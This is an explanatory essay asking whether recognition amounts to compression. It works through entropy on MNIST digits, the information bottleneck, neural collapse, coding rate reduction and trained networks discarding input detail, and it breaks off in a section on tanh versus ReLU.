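# Recognition as compression: do classifiers and human perception share one principle?

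## What it means to call recognition compression

Recognition means assigning an input, such as an image of a letter or the sound of a word, to a category that the recogniser already knows or has just learned. People do this whenever they read. Classifiers, which are programs that take an input and return one label from a fixed set, do it too. In everyday computing, compression means storing material in fewer bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Writers on pattern recognition, the brain and rationality have proposed that recognition and compression are fundamentally the same, because brains and programs both recognise something by mapping a large input to a small code.

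The proposal is fairly old and comes in stronger and weaker forms. Watanabe (1980), in *Pattern Recognition as Conceptual Morphogenesis*, described pattern recognition as a mental activity in which people adjust their concepts until they can see a form in objects. The paper brought that activity and various clustering algorithms under one principle of minimum entropy, where entropy is a measure of uncertainty. Heidemann and Ritter (2008), in *On the Contribution of Compression to Visual Pattern Recognition*, held that recognition programs are mostly task-specific but all rely on compressed representations of the input. Horace Barlow applied a similar idea to brains, hypothesizing that the senses code their input efficiently. A blog post by pchvykov (2021), *Our compressed perception*, gave a more casual version, in which the brain covers the space of possible sensations with a mesh of learned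 approximations. An incoming sensation "snaps to" the nearest point on the mesh, and the brain forgets the original. For example, someone who looks at a brown wooden table with light blue stripes and four thick bent legs typically sees "table". The post offers this as an intuition and reports no measurements.

### From 6,272 bits to 3.32

A classifier that recognizes a handwritten digit compresses an image into a label. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which researchers have tested classifiers since the 1990s, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel holds a grey level from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits, so the image takes 28 × 28 × 8 = 6,272 bits. The classifier returns one of ten labels. If the ten digits are equally common, a label takes about 3.32 bits, so the image takes nearly 1,900 times as many bits as the label.

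The odd-looking 3.32 is an entropy: the average number of yes-or-no questions that a good questioner needs to find out which of several possibilities occurred. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Entropy, and Short Codes*, part of a series on rationality that the website Read the Sequences hosts, works through two small cases. A system with eight equally likely states has an entropy of 3 bits, because three questions cut eight possibilities to four, then two, then one. A system whose four states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits, less than the 2 bits that four equally likely states would need. The questioner asks about the commonest state first and half the time can stop there:

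(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75

In general, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of state x and the sum runs over all states. For ten equally likely digits, this is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Identifying a single digit takes a whole number of yes-or-no questions, but the average per digit can approach 3.32 when many digits are identified together. For example, ten questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify any sequence of three digits at about 3.33 questions per digit.

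The figure of 6,272 counts the bits used to store an image. Nearly all of the 2^6272 possible grids look like television static and will never occur as handwritten digits, so the entropy of real digit images is far lower. Part of the drop from 6,272 to 3.32 therefore has nothing to do with recognition.

### The argument at its strongest

People write sevens with or without a crossbar, upright or leaning, in thin pen or thick marker. A recogniser has to give all of these the same response, so the response alone can't show which seven it was given. But it also has to give a seven and a one different responses, even when the two images differ by a single short stroke. Recognition is therefore a particular kind of compression, one that discards differences within a category and keeps differences between categories.

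Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They start from an equivalence relation: a rule that settles which inputs count as the same for the purposes at hand. A function M is a "maximal invariant" if M(x) = M(x′) exactly when x and x′ are equivalent. The "exactly when" runs both ways, so equivalent inputs always share a code and inputs that are not equivalent never do. M(x) works as an index of the classes. The theorem then gives the fewest bits from which someone can predict every label that respects the equivalence as well as from the original input. The answer is H(M(X)), the entropy of the class index, which also equals

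H(X) − H(X | M(X))

where the second term is the uncertainty that remains about the exact input once its class is known. Anyone willing to predict slightly worse, by δ bits of the standard logarithmic penalty, saves exactly δ bits of storage.

A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits. Someone who only needs to answer questions that don't depend on the order of the flips can store just the number of heads, which has an entropy of about 6 bits.

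If the only task is labelling, the class index is the label, and the minimum for a digit is again 3.32 bits. Dubois and colleagues wanted a more general code that would work for any task unaffected by a chosen set of distortions, such as shifts and crops. On one distorted MNIST digit, a standard neural compressor, designed to preserve the picture's appearance, needed 130 bits. Their invariant compressor needed 48 and returned a tidied version of the digit. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they cut storage more than a thousandfold compared with JPEG, with no loss of classification accuracy.

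This argument is strong, but it shows only that the recogniser's answer must discard information, not that the steps leading to it must. The theorem gives the minimum number of bits a recogniser needs, and one that keeps a hundred times as many may label every digit just as well.

### Three senses of compression

Much of the disagreement about whether recognition is compression comes from using one word for three properties.

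*Small output* means that the final answer takes far fewer bits than the input. In this sense, the claim that recognition is compression is true but almost trivial. It holds for every classifier with ten labels, and also for a light meter with two readings or a program that reports whether an image has an odd number of black pixels.

*Information loss* occurs when a representation, the pattern of activity that an input produces inside a network or a brain area, no longer determines that input. Nobody could then recover the input from the representation, even in principle. Whether a recogniser loses information in this sense is a fact about its internal workings.

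*Short description* means that someone can rebuild the data exactly from a shorter record plus a model. If a model assigns probability p(x) to an image, a coder can use it to store the image in about −log₂ p(x) bits. Arithmetic coding is one standard way to do this. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities of the first pixel's possible values, so likelier values get wider slices, and keeps the slice for the pixel's actual value. It then divides that slice for the second pixel, given the first, and continues through all 784 pixels. The record is the shortest binary number inside the last slice, and a decoder with the same model can retrace the divisions to recover every pixel.

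Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, measured how far this goes on MNIST. The PNG image format needed 2.79 bits per pixel and the general-purpose compressor gzip 1.64. A small neural network that they had trained on digits brought it down to 1.41. Liu, Mandt and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Lossless Compression with Probabilistic Circuits*, reached 1.24 with a model whose structure makes the required probabilities quick to compute. Multiplying by 784 puts these results on the same scale as the others:

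| What someone stores for one digit | Bits | What they can get back |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6,272 | The exact image |
| PNG file | 2,187 | The exact image |
| gzip file | 1,286 | The exact image |
| Record for a trained neural network | 1,105 | The exact image |
| Record for a probabilistic circuit | 972 | The exact image |
| Record for a neural compressor that aims at looks | 130 | A picture that looks right |
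| Record for an invariant compressor | 48 | A tidied digit |
| Label | 3.32 | The category |
| The answer "7", always | 0 | Nothing |

(The figures for exact recovery are averages over many test images and leave out the size of the model itself, while 130 and 48 belong to one distorted example, so the comparison is rough.)

The three properties need not occur together. The 972-bit record is short and loses no information, but producing it is not recognition, because two different sevens get different records and no part of either marks the digit as a seven. Setting the last four bits of every pixel to zero permanently reduces 256 grey levels to 16, yet the raw file still occupies 6,272 bits. A nearest-neighbour program recognises a digit by holding the whole image in memory, comparing it with stored examples and copying the label of the closest. Its output is small, but it loses no information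 until it answers.

Some researchers explicitly want the short description without the loss. In an opinion paper, *What Is Considered Complete for Visual Recognition?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that recognition systems fell far short of recognising everything that people can, and that more human labelling was very unlikely to close the gap. They instead proposed "learning-by-compression", which trains a network to represent images by compact features from which it can still recover the original. Dubois and colleagues would count dropping the slant of a seven as a saving of bits, but Xie and colleagues would count it as a failure, because people can see the slant.

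### The recogniser that always answers "7"

The last row of the table is the standard objection to explaining recognition by compression alone. A function that returns "7" for every input has an output of 0 bits, so no recogniser compresses more. But on equally common digits it is right one time in ten, the same as random guessing.

To state what has gone wrong, one needs mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, has a small example. X has eight equally likely states, so 3 bits, and Y has four, so 2 bits. If the two had nothing to do with each other, finding out both would take 5 questions. But suppose X and Y are always both odd or both even. Then 4 questions are enough, because whoever knows X already knows half the answer about Y. The missing question is the mutual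 information, 1 bit:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

In digit recognition, let X be the image, Y the true digit and T the code the recogniser produces. A perfect classifier has I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = 3.32 bits. Both quantities are zero for a function that always answers "7".

Requiring that the codes differ from one another is still too weak to repair the claim. A program that adds up the 784 grey levels and answers with the last digit of the total uses all ten labels about equally often, so I(X;T) is close to 3.32 bits, the same as for the perfect classifier. Yet its answer presumably tells you next to nothing about which digit somebody wrote. Recognition requires that different categories reliably get different codes. This means I(T;Y) must be high, and measuring the amount of compression can't show whether it is.

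I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;Y). *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, gives this rule, which is known as the data processing inequality. Processing an image can lose evidence about the digit but cannot create any. A trained reader has a better way of using the evidence than an untrained one, and that advantage is in the mapping from X to T.

I(X;T) also differs from the size of the code, H(T). A code made of the label plus 100 coin flips has an entropy of 103.32 bits but contains only 3.32 bits of information about the image. H(T) is the better measure of compression when the concern is storage, and I(X;T) is better when the concern is how much the code reveals about the input. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) replaced the I(X;T) of earlier work with H(T) to capture limits on representation rather than communication.

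### Choosing what to lose

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, is the mathematics of the fewest bits that keep errors below a given cost. Someone stores X as an approximation X′ and pays a penalty d(x,x′) for the mismatch. The task is to

minimise I(X;X′) subject to average d(X,X′) ≤ D

where D is the largest average penalty that the person will accept. With D at zero and a penalty for any wrong pixel, this is lossless storage. With D large enough, the best solution is to store nothing and return the same grey square every time.

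How good a compressed copy is then depends on the penalty, d. If d is the squared difference between pixels, moving a seven two pixels to the right incurs a large penalty, though a reader would still see a seven, while closing the top of a four to make a nine may incur only a small one. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, considered this the main problem with the theory, because choosing a distortion function means choosing which features matter, and often no one knows which do. They used speech as an example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave and keeps all the information about the words, but it loses the speaker's voice, so it works for dictation but not for identifying the speaker.

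Their remedy was to let a second variable settle what is relevant. Given a label Y (the transcript, say, or the speaker's name), a good code T holds as little as possible about the input and as much as possible about Y. In symbols, one chooses T to

minimise I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how many bits of input one bit about the label is worth. At β = 0, as Tishby and colleagues note, the solution sends every input to a single point. That is the function that always answers "7", and here it turns up as one end of a dial. As β grows, the code becomes more and more detailed.

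Digit classification shows the effect of β. In this example, each image has exactly one right label, and 972 bits stands in for the entropy of an image. Lower scores are better. At β = 2, the constant answer scores 0, the label scores 3.32 − 6.64 = −3.32, and a full copy of the image scores 972 − 6.64, or about 965, so the label is best. At β = 1/2, the label scores 3.32 − 1.66 = +1.66, which is worse than the constant's 0. The best choice switches directly from the constant to the label at β = 1.

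In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018), Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk proved that this happens whenever the input fixes the label. They attach β to the other term, so their formula looks like the reverse of Tishby's. Partial compression is possible, but a trivial recipe achieves it perfectly by outputting the correct label with some probability and a constant otherwise. As the bottleneck tightens, nothing in the formula favours merging photographs of border collies with those of golden retrievers before merging either with photographs of teapots. When Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a modified objective that does allow intermediate solutions, one run sorted the ten digits into three groups: the ones, the sevens, and everything else. Other runs with the same setting grouped them differently.

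The information bottleneck deals well enough with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, by penalizing it. But it counts only the bits a code keeps about the label, regardless of which categories the code groups together. It also describes an ideal code, and researchers dispute whether ordinary training pushes networks towards one.

### Words and abstractions as codes

All these formulas assume categories chosen in advance, such as the ten digits. Writers on rationality have used the same mathematics to ask which categories are worth having.

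Yudkowsky's answer starts from the scarcity of short codes. In his four-state example, the codes are 1, 01, 001 and 000. Shortening 000 to 10 would make the message 1001 ambiguous, since it could mean 1 followed by 001 or 10 followed by 01. Short codes are limited, so they have to go to the things people mention most. He sees the same pattern in language, where "chair" is shorter than "recliner" or "furniture" and people mostly talk at the level of chairs.

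A word for a combination of properties is worth having only if the properties occur together more often than they would by chance. Yudkowsky gives a table in which one property has probability 3/8 and another 1/4. If they were independent, they would occur together 6 times in 64, but in the table they do so 8 times in 64. Naming the properties separately takes 1.42 + 2 = 3.42 bits, while a single word for the pair takes 3. If the properties were independent, the word would save nothing. Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. If green-eyed people are no more likely than others to have black hair, and wiggins have nothing else in common, the word is a mistake because it implies a cluster that does not exist. He pictures every object as a point in "Thingspace", a space with an axis for each property, where good words correspond to the dense regions.

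A count of output bits doesn't measure what a label lets people infer. Someone who recognises a shape as human can infer that it has broad nails and that hemlock would poison it, though neither fact was visible. The word "human" is short because speaker and listener share a model that supplies the rest. This is compression in the sense of short description, and it suggests that small codes are worth having because of what they let people predict.

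In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, similarly proposes that to abstract is to keep the information about a thing that is relevant "far away" and discard the rest. A person who types 4+3 into a computer can ignore the voltages in the processor, because a few microns from the circuit they affect things only through the numbers they represent. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points with a mass and a position. Formally, a summary f(X) is good enough if the probabilities of all the far-away variables are the same given f(X) as given X. His *Public Static* uses the example of a street map, which omits potholes, water mains and the width of the streets but is still enough to answer most questions about how to get somewhere.

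What counts as far away determines which information is relevant, as Y does in the bottleneck. A sorting office needs only the label of a handwritten 7, because the digit determines which town the letter goes to. For a forensic examiner trying to identify the writer, the label hardly matters, but the slant and pressure do.

Wentworth's later work bears more directly on whether brains and machines share a principle, because it concerns when two minds must arrive at matching concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They call a hidden variable "natural" if the observations are independent once the variable is known (mediation) and the variable can be worked out from any single observation (redundancy). The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both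 conditions. It can be worked out from any large chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of another. The colour of a bicycle is also redundant across small patches of a photograph.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural variable in one agent's model is always a function of the other agent's variables, provided that those also mediate. A variable that mediates between two observations makes them independent, so it must contain whatever they have in common. They also prove that no weaker condition gives this guarantee. Approximate versions of the result hold too, which matters because exact natural variables are rare.

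Handwritten digits fit the conditions poorly, at least if the observations are the top and bottom halves of one image. Redundancy fails because the lower half of a seven may look like the lower half of a nine. Mediation also fails, because even among sevens, a thick, leaning stroke in the top half predicts a thick, leaning stroke in the bottom half. The two halves most clearly share the handwriting style, which a digit recogniser is supposed to ignore. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a person and a program will form the same ten categories from pixels alone. In practice, both learn the categories from people who have already agreed on them.

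Readers of Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* have objected to the broader conjecture that many kinds of mind converge on the same abstractions. One pointed to traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer by tracking a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding this method, and the navigators had as much trouble with maps drawn from above. Both groups had the same kind of brain and were on the same sea, but their tools and tasks had given them different concepts. The reply in the discussion is that minds need not use all the same abstractions; people who never meet snow, for example, will have no concept of it. The claim is only that the available abstractions are separate enough for two people who both have a concept of snow to mean the same thing by it. This weaker thesis is more believable,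 and it leaves room for the task to play a large part in determining which code a recogniser ends up with.

A claim that a recogniser compresses is therefore incomplete unless it states what goes in (measured as storage or as entropy), what comes out, what information the system loses in between, and what it keeps. Lost information is different from information the system keeps but leaves out of its answer, which can include details the task doesn't need, such as slant.

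## How a network turns a handwritten digit into one of ten labels

The standard digit classifier is a neural network, a chain of layers in which each layer calculates a new set of numbers from the previous set. The calculations depend on weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, an early network of this kind, recognized handwritten digits in 1980. According to the University of Basel's *Pattern Recognition*, its early layers responded to lines and curves, higher layers combined these into parts of digits, and units at the top responded to whole digits. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small grids of weights across an image, still follow this plan. The example below has only about 20,000 weights. The MNIST dataset supplies 60,000 images for training such a network and 10,000 for testing.

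### From 784 pixels to ten scores

The first layer consists of filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Suppose ink counts as 1 and paper as 0, and a filter has +1 in its top two rows, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom two. The sum is 0 over solid ink or blank paper, and 10 over a patch with ink in the top two rows and paper below. A high value marks the lower edge of a horizontal stroke, such as the bar of a 7. The network then replaces any negative sums with zero.

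A 5 × 5 filter fits into a 28 × 28 image in 24 × 24 positions. A layer with eight filters therefore produces 24 × 24 × 8 = 4,608 values, nearly six times the number of pixels in the image.

The network then pools the values, keeping only the largest from each 2 by 2 block, which leaves 1,152. Pooling discards the largest value's position within its block, which gives the network a small amount of invariance. For example, the pooled values don't change if the bar of the 7 moves by one pixel and its edge stays inside the same blocks.

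The second set has sixteen filters, which work on the output of the first. Each covers a 5 by 5 patch across all eight earlier maps, so it can respond to a combination, such as a horizontal edge that meets a diagonal one at the corner of a 7. Pooling again leaves 256 values. The last hidden layer computes 64 weighted sums of these values, again setting negatives to zero, and the output layer turns the 64 results into ten scores, one per digit.

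| Stage | Arrangement | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| Eight filters | 24 × 24 × 8 | 4,608 |
| Pooling | 12 × 12 × 8 | 1,152 |
| Sixteen filters | 8 × 8 × 16 | 1,024 |
| Pooling | 4 × 4 × 16 | 256 |
| Last hidden layer | 64 | 64 |
| Scores | 10 | 10 |
| Label | 1 | 1 |

The number of values is a poor guide to the amount of information. The data processing inequality implies that the rise to 4,608 values adds no evidence about the digit, and the fall to 64 does not prove that the network has lost any information. At 32 bits each, 64 values take up 2,048 bits, and 972 bits are enough to store an average MNIST digit exactly. The ten scores take up 320 bits, which makes them the first stage too small to store such a digit exactly. Researchers have to measure how much of the image the hidden layers of trained networks keep.

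### Cross-entropy

The scores can be any numbers. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j)

Suppose an image of a 7 gets a score of 5 for "7", 3 for "9", 2 for "1" and 0 for each of the other seven digits. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 and seven 1s, which add up to 182.9. The network divides each exponential by this sum, which gives "7" a probability of 0.81, "9" 0.11, "1" 0.04 and the rest about 0.005 each. It returns the most probable label, "7".

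Training requires a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. In bits, the loss here is −log₂ 0.81, or 0.30. If the writer had meant a 9, the loss would be 3.19 bits. A network that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 3.32 bits, the full entropy of the label.

The training algorithm takes a batch of images and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers their average loss. For this image, it pushes the score for "7" up in proportion to the probability the network gave to the other nine digits, 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. It pushes each of the other nine scores down in proportion to that digit's share of the 0.19.

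These pushes continue after the network has the right answer. If the score for "7" rises from 5 to 10, the label stays the same but the loss falls from 0.30 bits to about 0.002. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap between the correct label's score and the others always lowers it further.

A low loss guarantees that the code contains information about the digit, which is one half of the information bottleneck's objective. The average loss on new images can't be lower than the uncertainty about the digit that remains once the code is known. If that loss is 0.1 bits, the code must contain at least 3.22 bits about the digit. The loss doesn't include the other half of the objective, a penalty on information about the image, because cross-entropy depends only on the ten scores and the correct label. Two networks that produce the same scores therefore have the same loss, even if one's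 last hidden layer preserves the slant and thickness of every stroke and the other's preserves neither.

### Neural collapse

The loss does not require compression, but something very like it often happens. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after a network labels practically every training image correctly. They trained three types of network on seven image collections, including MNIST, for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training images), then examined the last hidden layer. In the small network above, this layer has 64 values, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point.

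As training went on, the points for images of the same class gathered at their average. The class averages, seen from their common centre, moved to equal distances and equal angles. The cosine of the angle between any two of them approached

−1 / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. With three classes this gives 120 degrees, as in an equilateral triangle, and with four it gives the corners of a tetrahedron. With ten the cosine is −1/9 and the angle about 96 degrees, the widest that ten equally spaced directions can have. The weights behind each score also lined up with the average of the matching class. The network's answer came to agree with a very simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest average, much as a nearest-neighbour program would with one stored example per digit.

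In the limit of long training, every training image of a 7 has the same code, as far as possible from the codes of the other nine digits. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse, and it is the clearest literal example of small, distinguishable codes. Each image's code then contains only the 3.32 bits needed to pick one of ten labels.

They also argued that collapse is beneficial. On MNIST, one network's test accuracy rose from 99.32% when it first fitted the training images to 99.71% at the end of training. On ImageNet, however, test accuracy fell for two of the three networks over the same period.

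The tendency to collapse seems to come largely from weight decay, a standard addition to training that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. A network can lower its loss by making its weights larger, which widens the gaps between scores. Weight decay discourages large weights, so the network does better to widen the gaps by how it arranges its codes. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves a version of this for two types of network. When the classes are equally common, the best possible solutions are approximately collapsed, and the approximation improves with depth. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds these solutions.

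Whether this collapse occurs depends on details that have little to do with recognition. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,900 training runs on MNIST and two other datasets. In runs of realistic length, networks did not collapse without weight decay. Networks trained with Adam often collapsed, but those trained with AdamW did not. These two popular training algorithms differ in how they apply the decay. Adam adds it to the gradient of the loss before rescaling, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately.

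Part of the reason is how the pushes add up. The upward push on the correct score exactly balances the nine downward ones, so in the simplest training algorithm the loss can't change the sum of the ten sets of output weights. Only weight decay changes it, shrinking it to zero, as full collapse requires. Adam and AdamW rescale each push, and in the extreme case where only the sign is kept, one push up and nine down no longer cancel. For a simplified model of this case, Zhao and colleagues proved that the sum settles away from zero if weight decay is applied separately from the rescaled pushes, as in AdamW.

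Moving gradually from one algorithm to the other on MNIST, with the total decay fixed, changed the measures of collapse smoothly but hardly changed accuracy on held-out images. This is strong evidence that a network can recognise digits well without full collapse. But collapse failed only partly under AdamW. In its most collapsed run, each class was as tightly gathered as with any other algorithm, and the main defect was that the output weights didn't line up with the class averages. An argument about compact codes depends more on the gathering than on the alignment.

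Rupa (2026) found in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* that collapse can also be very slow. One network trained with cross-entropy alone labelled every training image correctly from epoch 10, but after 600 epochs its spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, was still above 0.076. Rupa's usual criterion for collapse is 0.01. Rupa's networks reached that criterion after a switch to a loss based on squared errors. Both too much and too little weight decay prevented collapse.

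The most serious limitation is that all this describes images the network has trained on, while a recogniser is useful because it works on new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, also measured the spread of test images. In every collection they tried, including MNIST, the test images stayed much more scattered than the training images.

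Hui and colleagues also showed that collapse can make a network less useful for a new task. They trained a network to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, saved copies at different stages, and retrained each copy to name all ten digits. The more collapsed a copy was, the worse it did. A fully collapsed odd-even code has only two values, each covering five digits, so a guess from that code alone would be right only one time in five.

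Real networks stop short of that limit, and the variation that remains can be surprisingly informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. They trained a network on the five merged labels until it collapsed by the usual measures, but each group still contained two smaller clusters. A clustering program that never saw the original labels could separate them, and a simple classifier trained on the result recovered the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, nearly matching a network trained on all ten labels. The collapsed code is therefore as small as the label only if one ignores the remaining variation.

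Collapse is also neither necessary nor sufficient for good recognition. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, note that reversible networks match the best accuracy despite having very limited capacity for collapse. *CÆNL* (2026) cites an analysis by Hong and Ling in which shallow networks trained on weak signals collapse but still do badly on new data.

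### Maximal coding rate reduction

Yi Ma and his colleagues turned the compression argument into a training objective. They criticize cross-entropy for fitting labels even when the labels are wrong, and for leaving the structure of the hidden layers unclear. In *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020) proposed training a network by measuring its codes directly.

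Let Z be a table with m columns, one for each image, where each column is a code of d numbers. The approximate number of bits per image needed to store these codes with an error of at most ε is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + (d / mε²) ZZᵀ )

The determinant, det, measures volume. R is large when the codes spread out in many directions and small when they lie along one line. The same calculation for each class separately, weighted by the number of images m_j in class j, gives

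R_c(Z) = Σ_j (m_j / 2m) log₂ det( I + (d / m_jε²) Z_jZ_jᵀ )

Training then maximises the coding rate reduction,

ΔR = R(Z) − R_c(Z)

which means expanding the code of the whole dataset while shrinking the code of each class. The codes must have a fixed length, because otherwise a network could raise ΔR just by multiplying all its codes by a large number.

Suppose, for example, that two classes are equally common and their codes are arrows of length 1 in a plane, with ε² = 0.5, so that d/ε² = 4. If every image gets the same arrow, as with the recogniser that always answers "7", R and R_c are both ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16 bits, and ΔR is 0. If the arrows of one class are at right angles to those of the other, R rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while R_c stays at 1.16, so ΔR is 0.42 bits. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution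 Generalisation* that no other arrangement of two such classes gives a higher ΔR.

Ten arrows at right angles to one another also form the equal angles of neural collapse when measured from the average of their tips. Neural collapse and maximal coding rate reduction are therefore compatible in how they separate classes, but they differ in how they arrange examples within a class. Neural collapse brings each class to a point. Yu and colleagues proved that maximal coding rate reduction, if ε is small enough, spreads each class over all the dimensions of its allotted space while keeping different classes at right angles. In their network for CIFAR-10, each class took up more than ten dimensions. Such a code can record details like the slant of a seven. It is compact compared with the code for the whole dataset, but much larger than a label.

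Coding rate reduction had its largest advantage over cross-entropy when many training labels were wrong. Yu and colleagues replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained the same network with each objective. With a tenth of the labels corrupted, accuracy was almost equal, at 91.16% for coding rate reduction and 90.91% for cross-entropy. With half corrupted, it was 84.30% and 60.37%. Yu and colleagues left open why the method is so robust.

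Later work used the objective to design the network as well as to train it. In CRATE, a version of the transformer (the architecture behind most language models), each layer takes one approximate step to compress the codes and another to make them sparse, meaning mostly zeros. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook from Ma's group, goes much further, presenting compression as a universal principle for learning and interpreting ordinary convolutional networks and transformers as algorithms that compress data step by step. This shows that such networks can be read as compressors, but measurements would be needed to show that a network trained with cross-entropy actually lowers a coding rate from layer to layer.

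Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) present one of the newest designs in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*. They moved the expansion term from the architecture to the training loss, which let them remove about 31% of CRATE's parameters. They trained their network and CRATE without labels, froze both, and fitted a simple classifier on top of each. Their network reached 88.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.54% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, compared with 89.18% and 63.56% for CRATE. A network that Papyan and colleagues trained with labels in 2020 had already reached 91.19% and 76.56%. The comparison is rough because labels make the task easier, but so far these designs have done more to clarify the mathematics than to improve recognition.

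Zhou and colleagues found a more basic problem. The objective doesn't specify which differences between classes to encode. They used the objective to train a network on Waterbirds, bird pictures in which 95% of the training waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. On test pictures with the backgrounds swapped, accuracy was 46.84%, below chance for two classes. For waterbirds on land, it was 10.90%.

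In their two-class model, such a bad code can score almost as high as the best possible one. Suppose the background disagrees with the label in 1% of training pictures, and a network encodes only the background. With the same settings as before, ΔR is 0.40 bits, and the highest possible value is 0.42. If the relationship then reverses, so that the background disagrees 99% of the time, the classifier is wrong 99% of the time, even though its codes are still compact and well separated. Cross-entropy can lead to a similar mistake, because a background that always matched the label in training would lower the loss as much as the bird would.

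### What the ten labels leave out

An MNIST image records where the ink is but not the order of the pen strokes, so a program could at best infer that order from the shape. The pixels do contain slant, thickness and signs of who the writer was, and these may survive into the hidden layers, but not into the label. The University of Basel's account describes this approach to classification as a direct mapping from input to output that doesn't model how the images came about, so the classifier contains no procedure for writing a digit.

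The network also has no way to answer "this is not a digit". If the input is the letter A, softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the ten digits. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 100 from all ten leaves every probability unchanged. Even if the network gave uniformly low scores to an image that resembled no digit, the probabilities would not show it. A programmer can reject answers whose highest probability is too low, but a network trained only on digits may still give a letter a high probability. An eleventh label, "other", would need its own training examples, and images of non-digits vary far more than images of sevens.

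## Whether trained classifiers discard the image

A classifier's answer leaves out the slant of a 7, but its hidden layers may still contain it. Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether ordinary training removes such details from the hidden layers, and whether removing them helps a network recognise new images. Much of the disagreement turned out to be about how to measure how much detail the layers lose.

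### The two-phase claim

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks on an artificial task. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, so there were 4,096 possible inputs, and the network had to sort them into two classes. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Nearly every unit passed its weighted sum through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1.

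The task was small enough to calculate mutual information by counting. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each unit's output with its bin number, and ran all 4,096 inputs through the network. From the counts they calculated I(X;T), the mutual information between the input X and a layer T, and I(T;Y), the mutual information between that layer and the label Y. They plotted the two against each other during training, in a chart called the information plane.

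Fifty networks trained from different random starting weights all followed much the same path. Their layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input for thousands more. The loss function contained no penalty that could explain this second phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to randomness in training. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so the change to the weights varies from batch to batch. At first, the average change was much larger than this variation. After about 350 epochs, the error was small and the variation was larger than the average change, so the weights wandered at random among settings that still fitted the data. They argued that this wandering erases details of the input that the label doesn't need, and believed it largely explains why deep networks do well on new examples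 instead of just memorising old ones.

If they were right, ordinary training would make a network better at recognition by making it discard information about the input, which would strongly support the view that recognition is compression. But when they trained on 5% of the inputs instead of 85%, the compression phase also removed a lot of information about the label. On MNIST, they checked only that the weight updates became noisy, and didn't measure the information.

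### Tanh and ReLU

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training.

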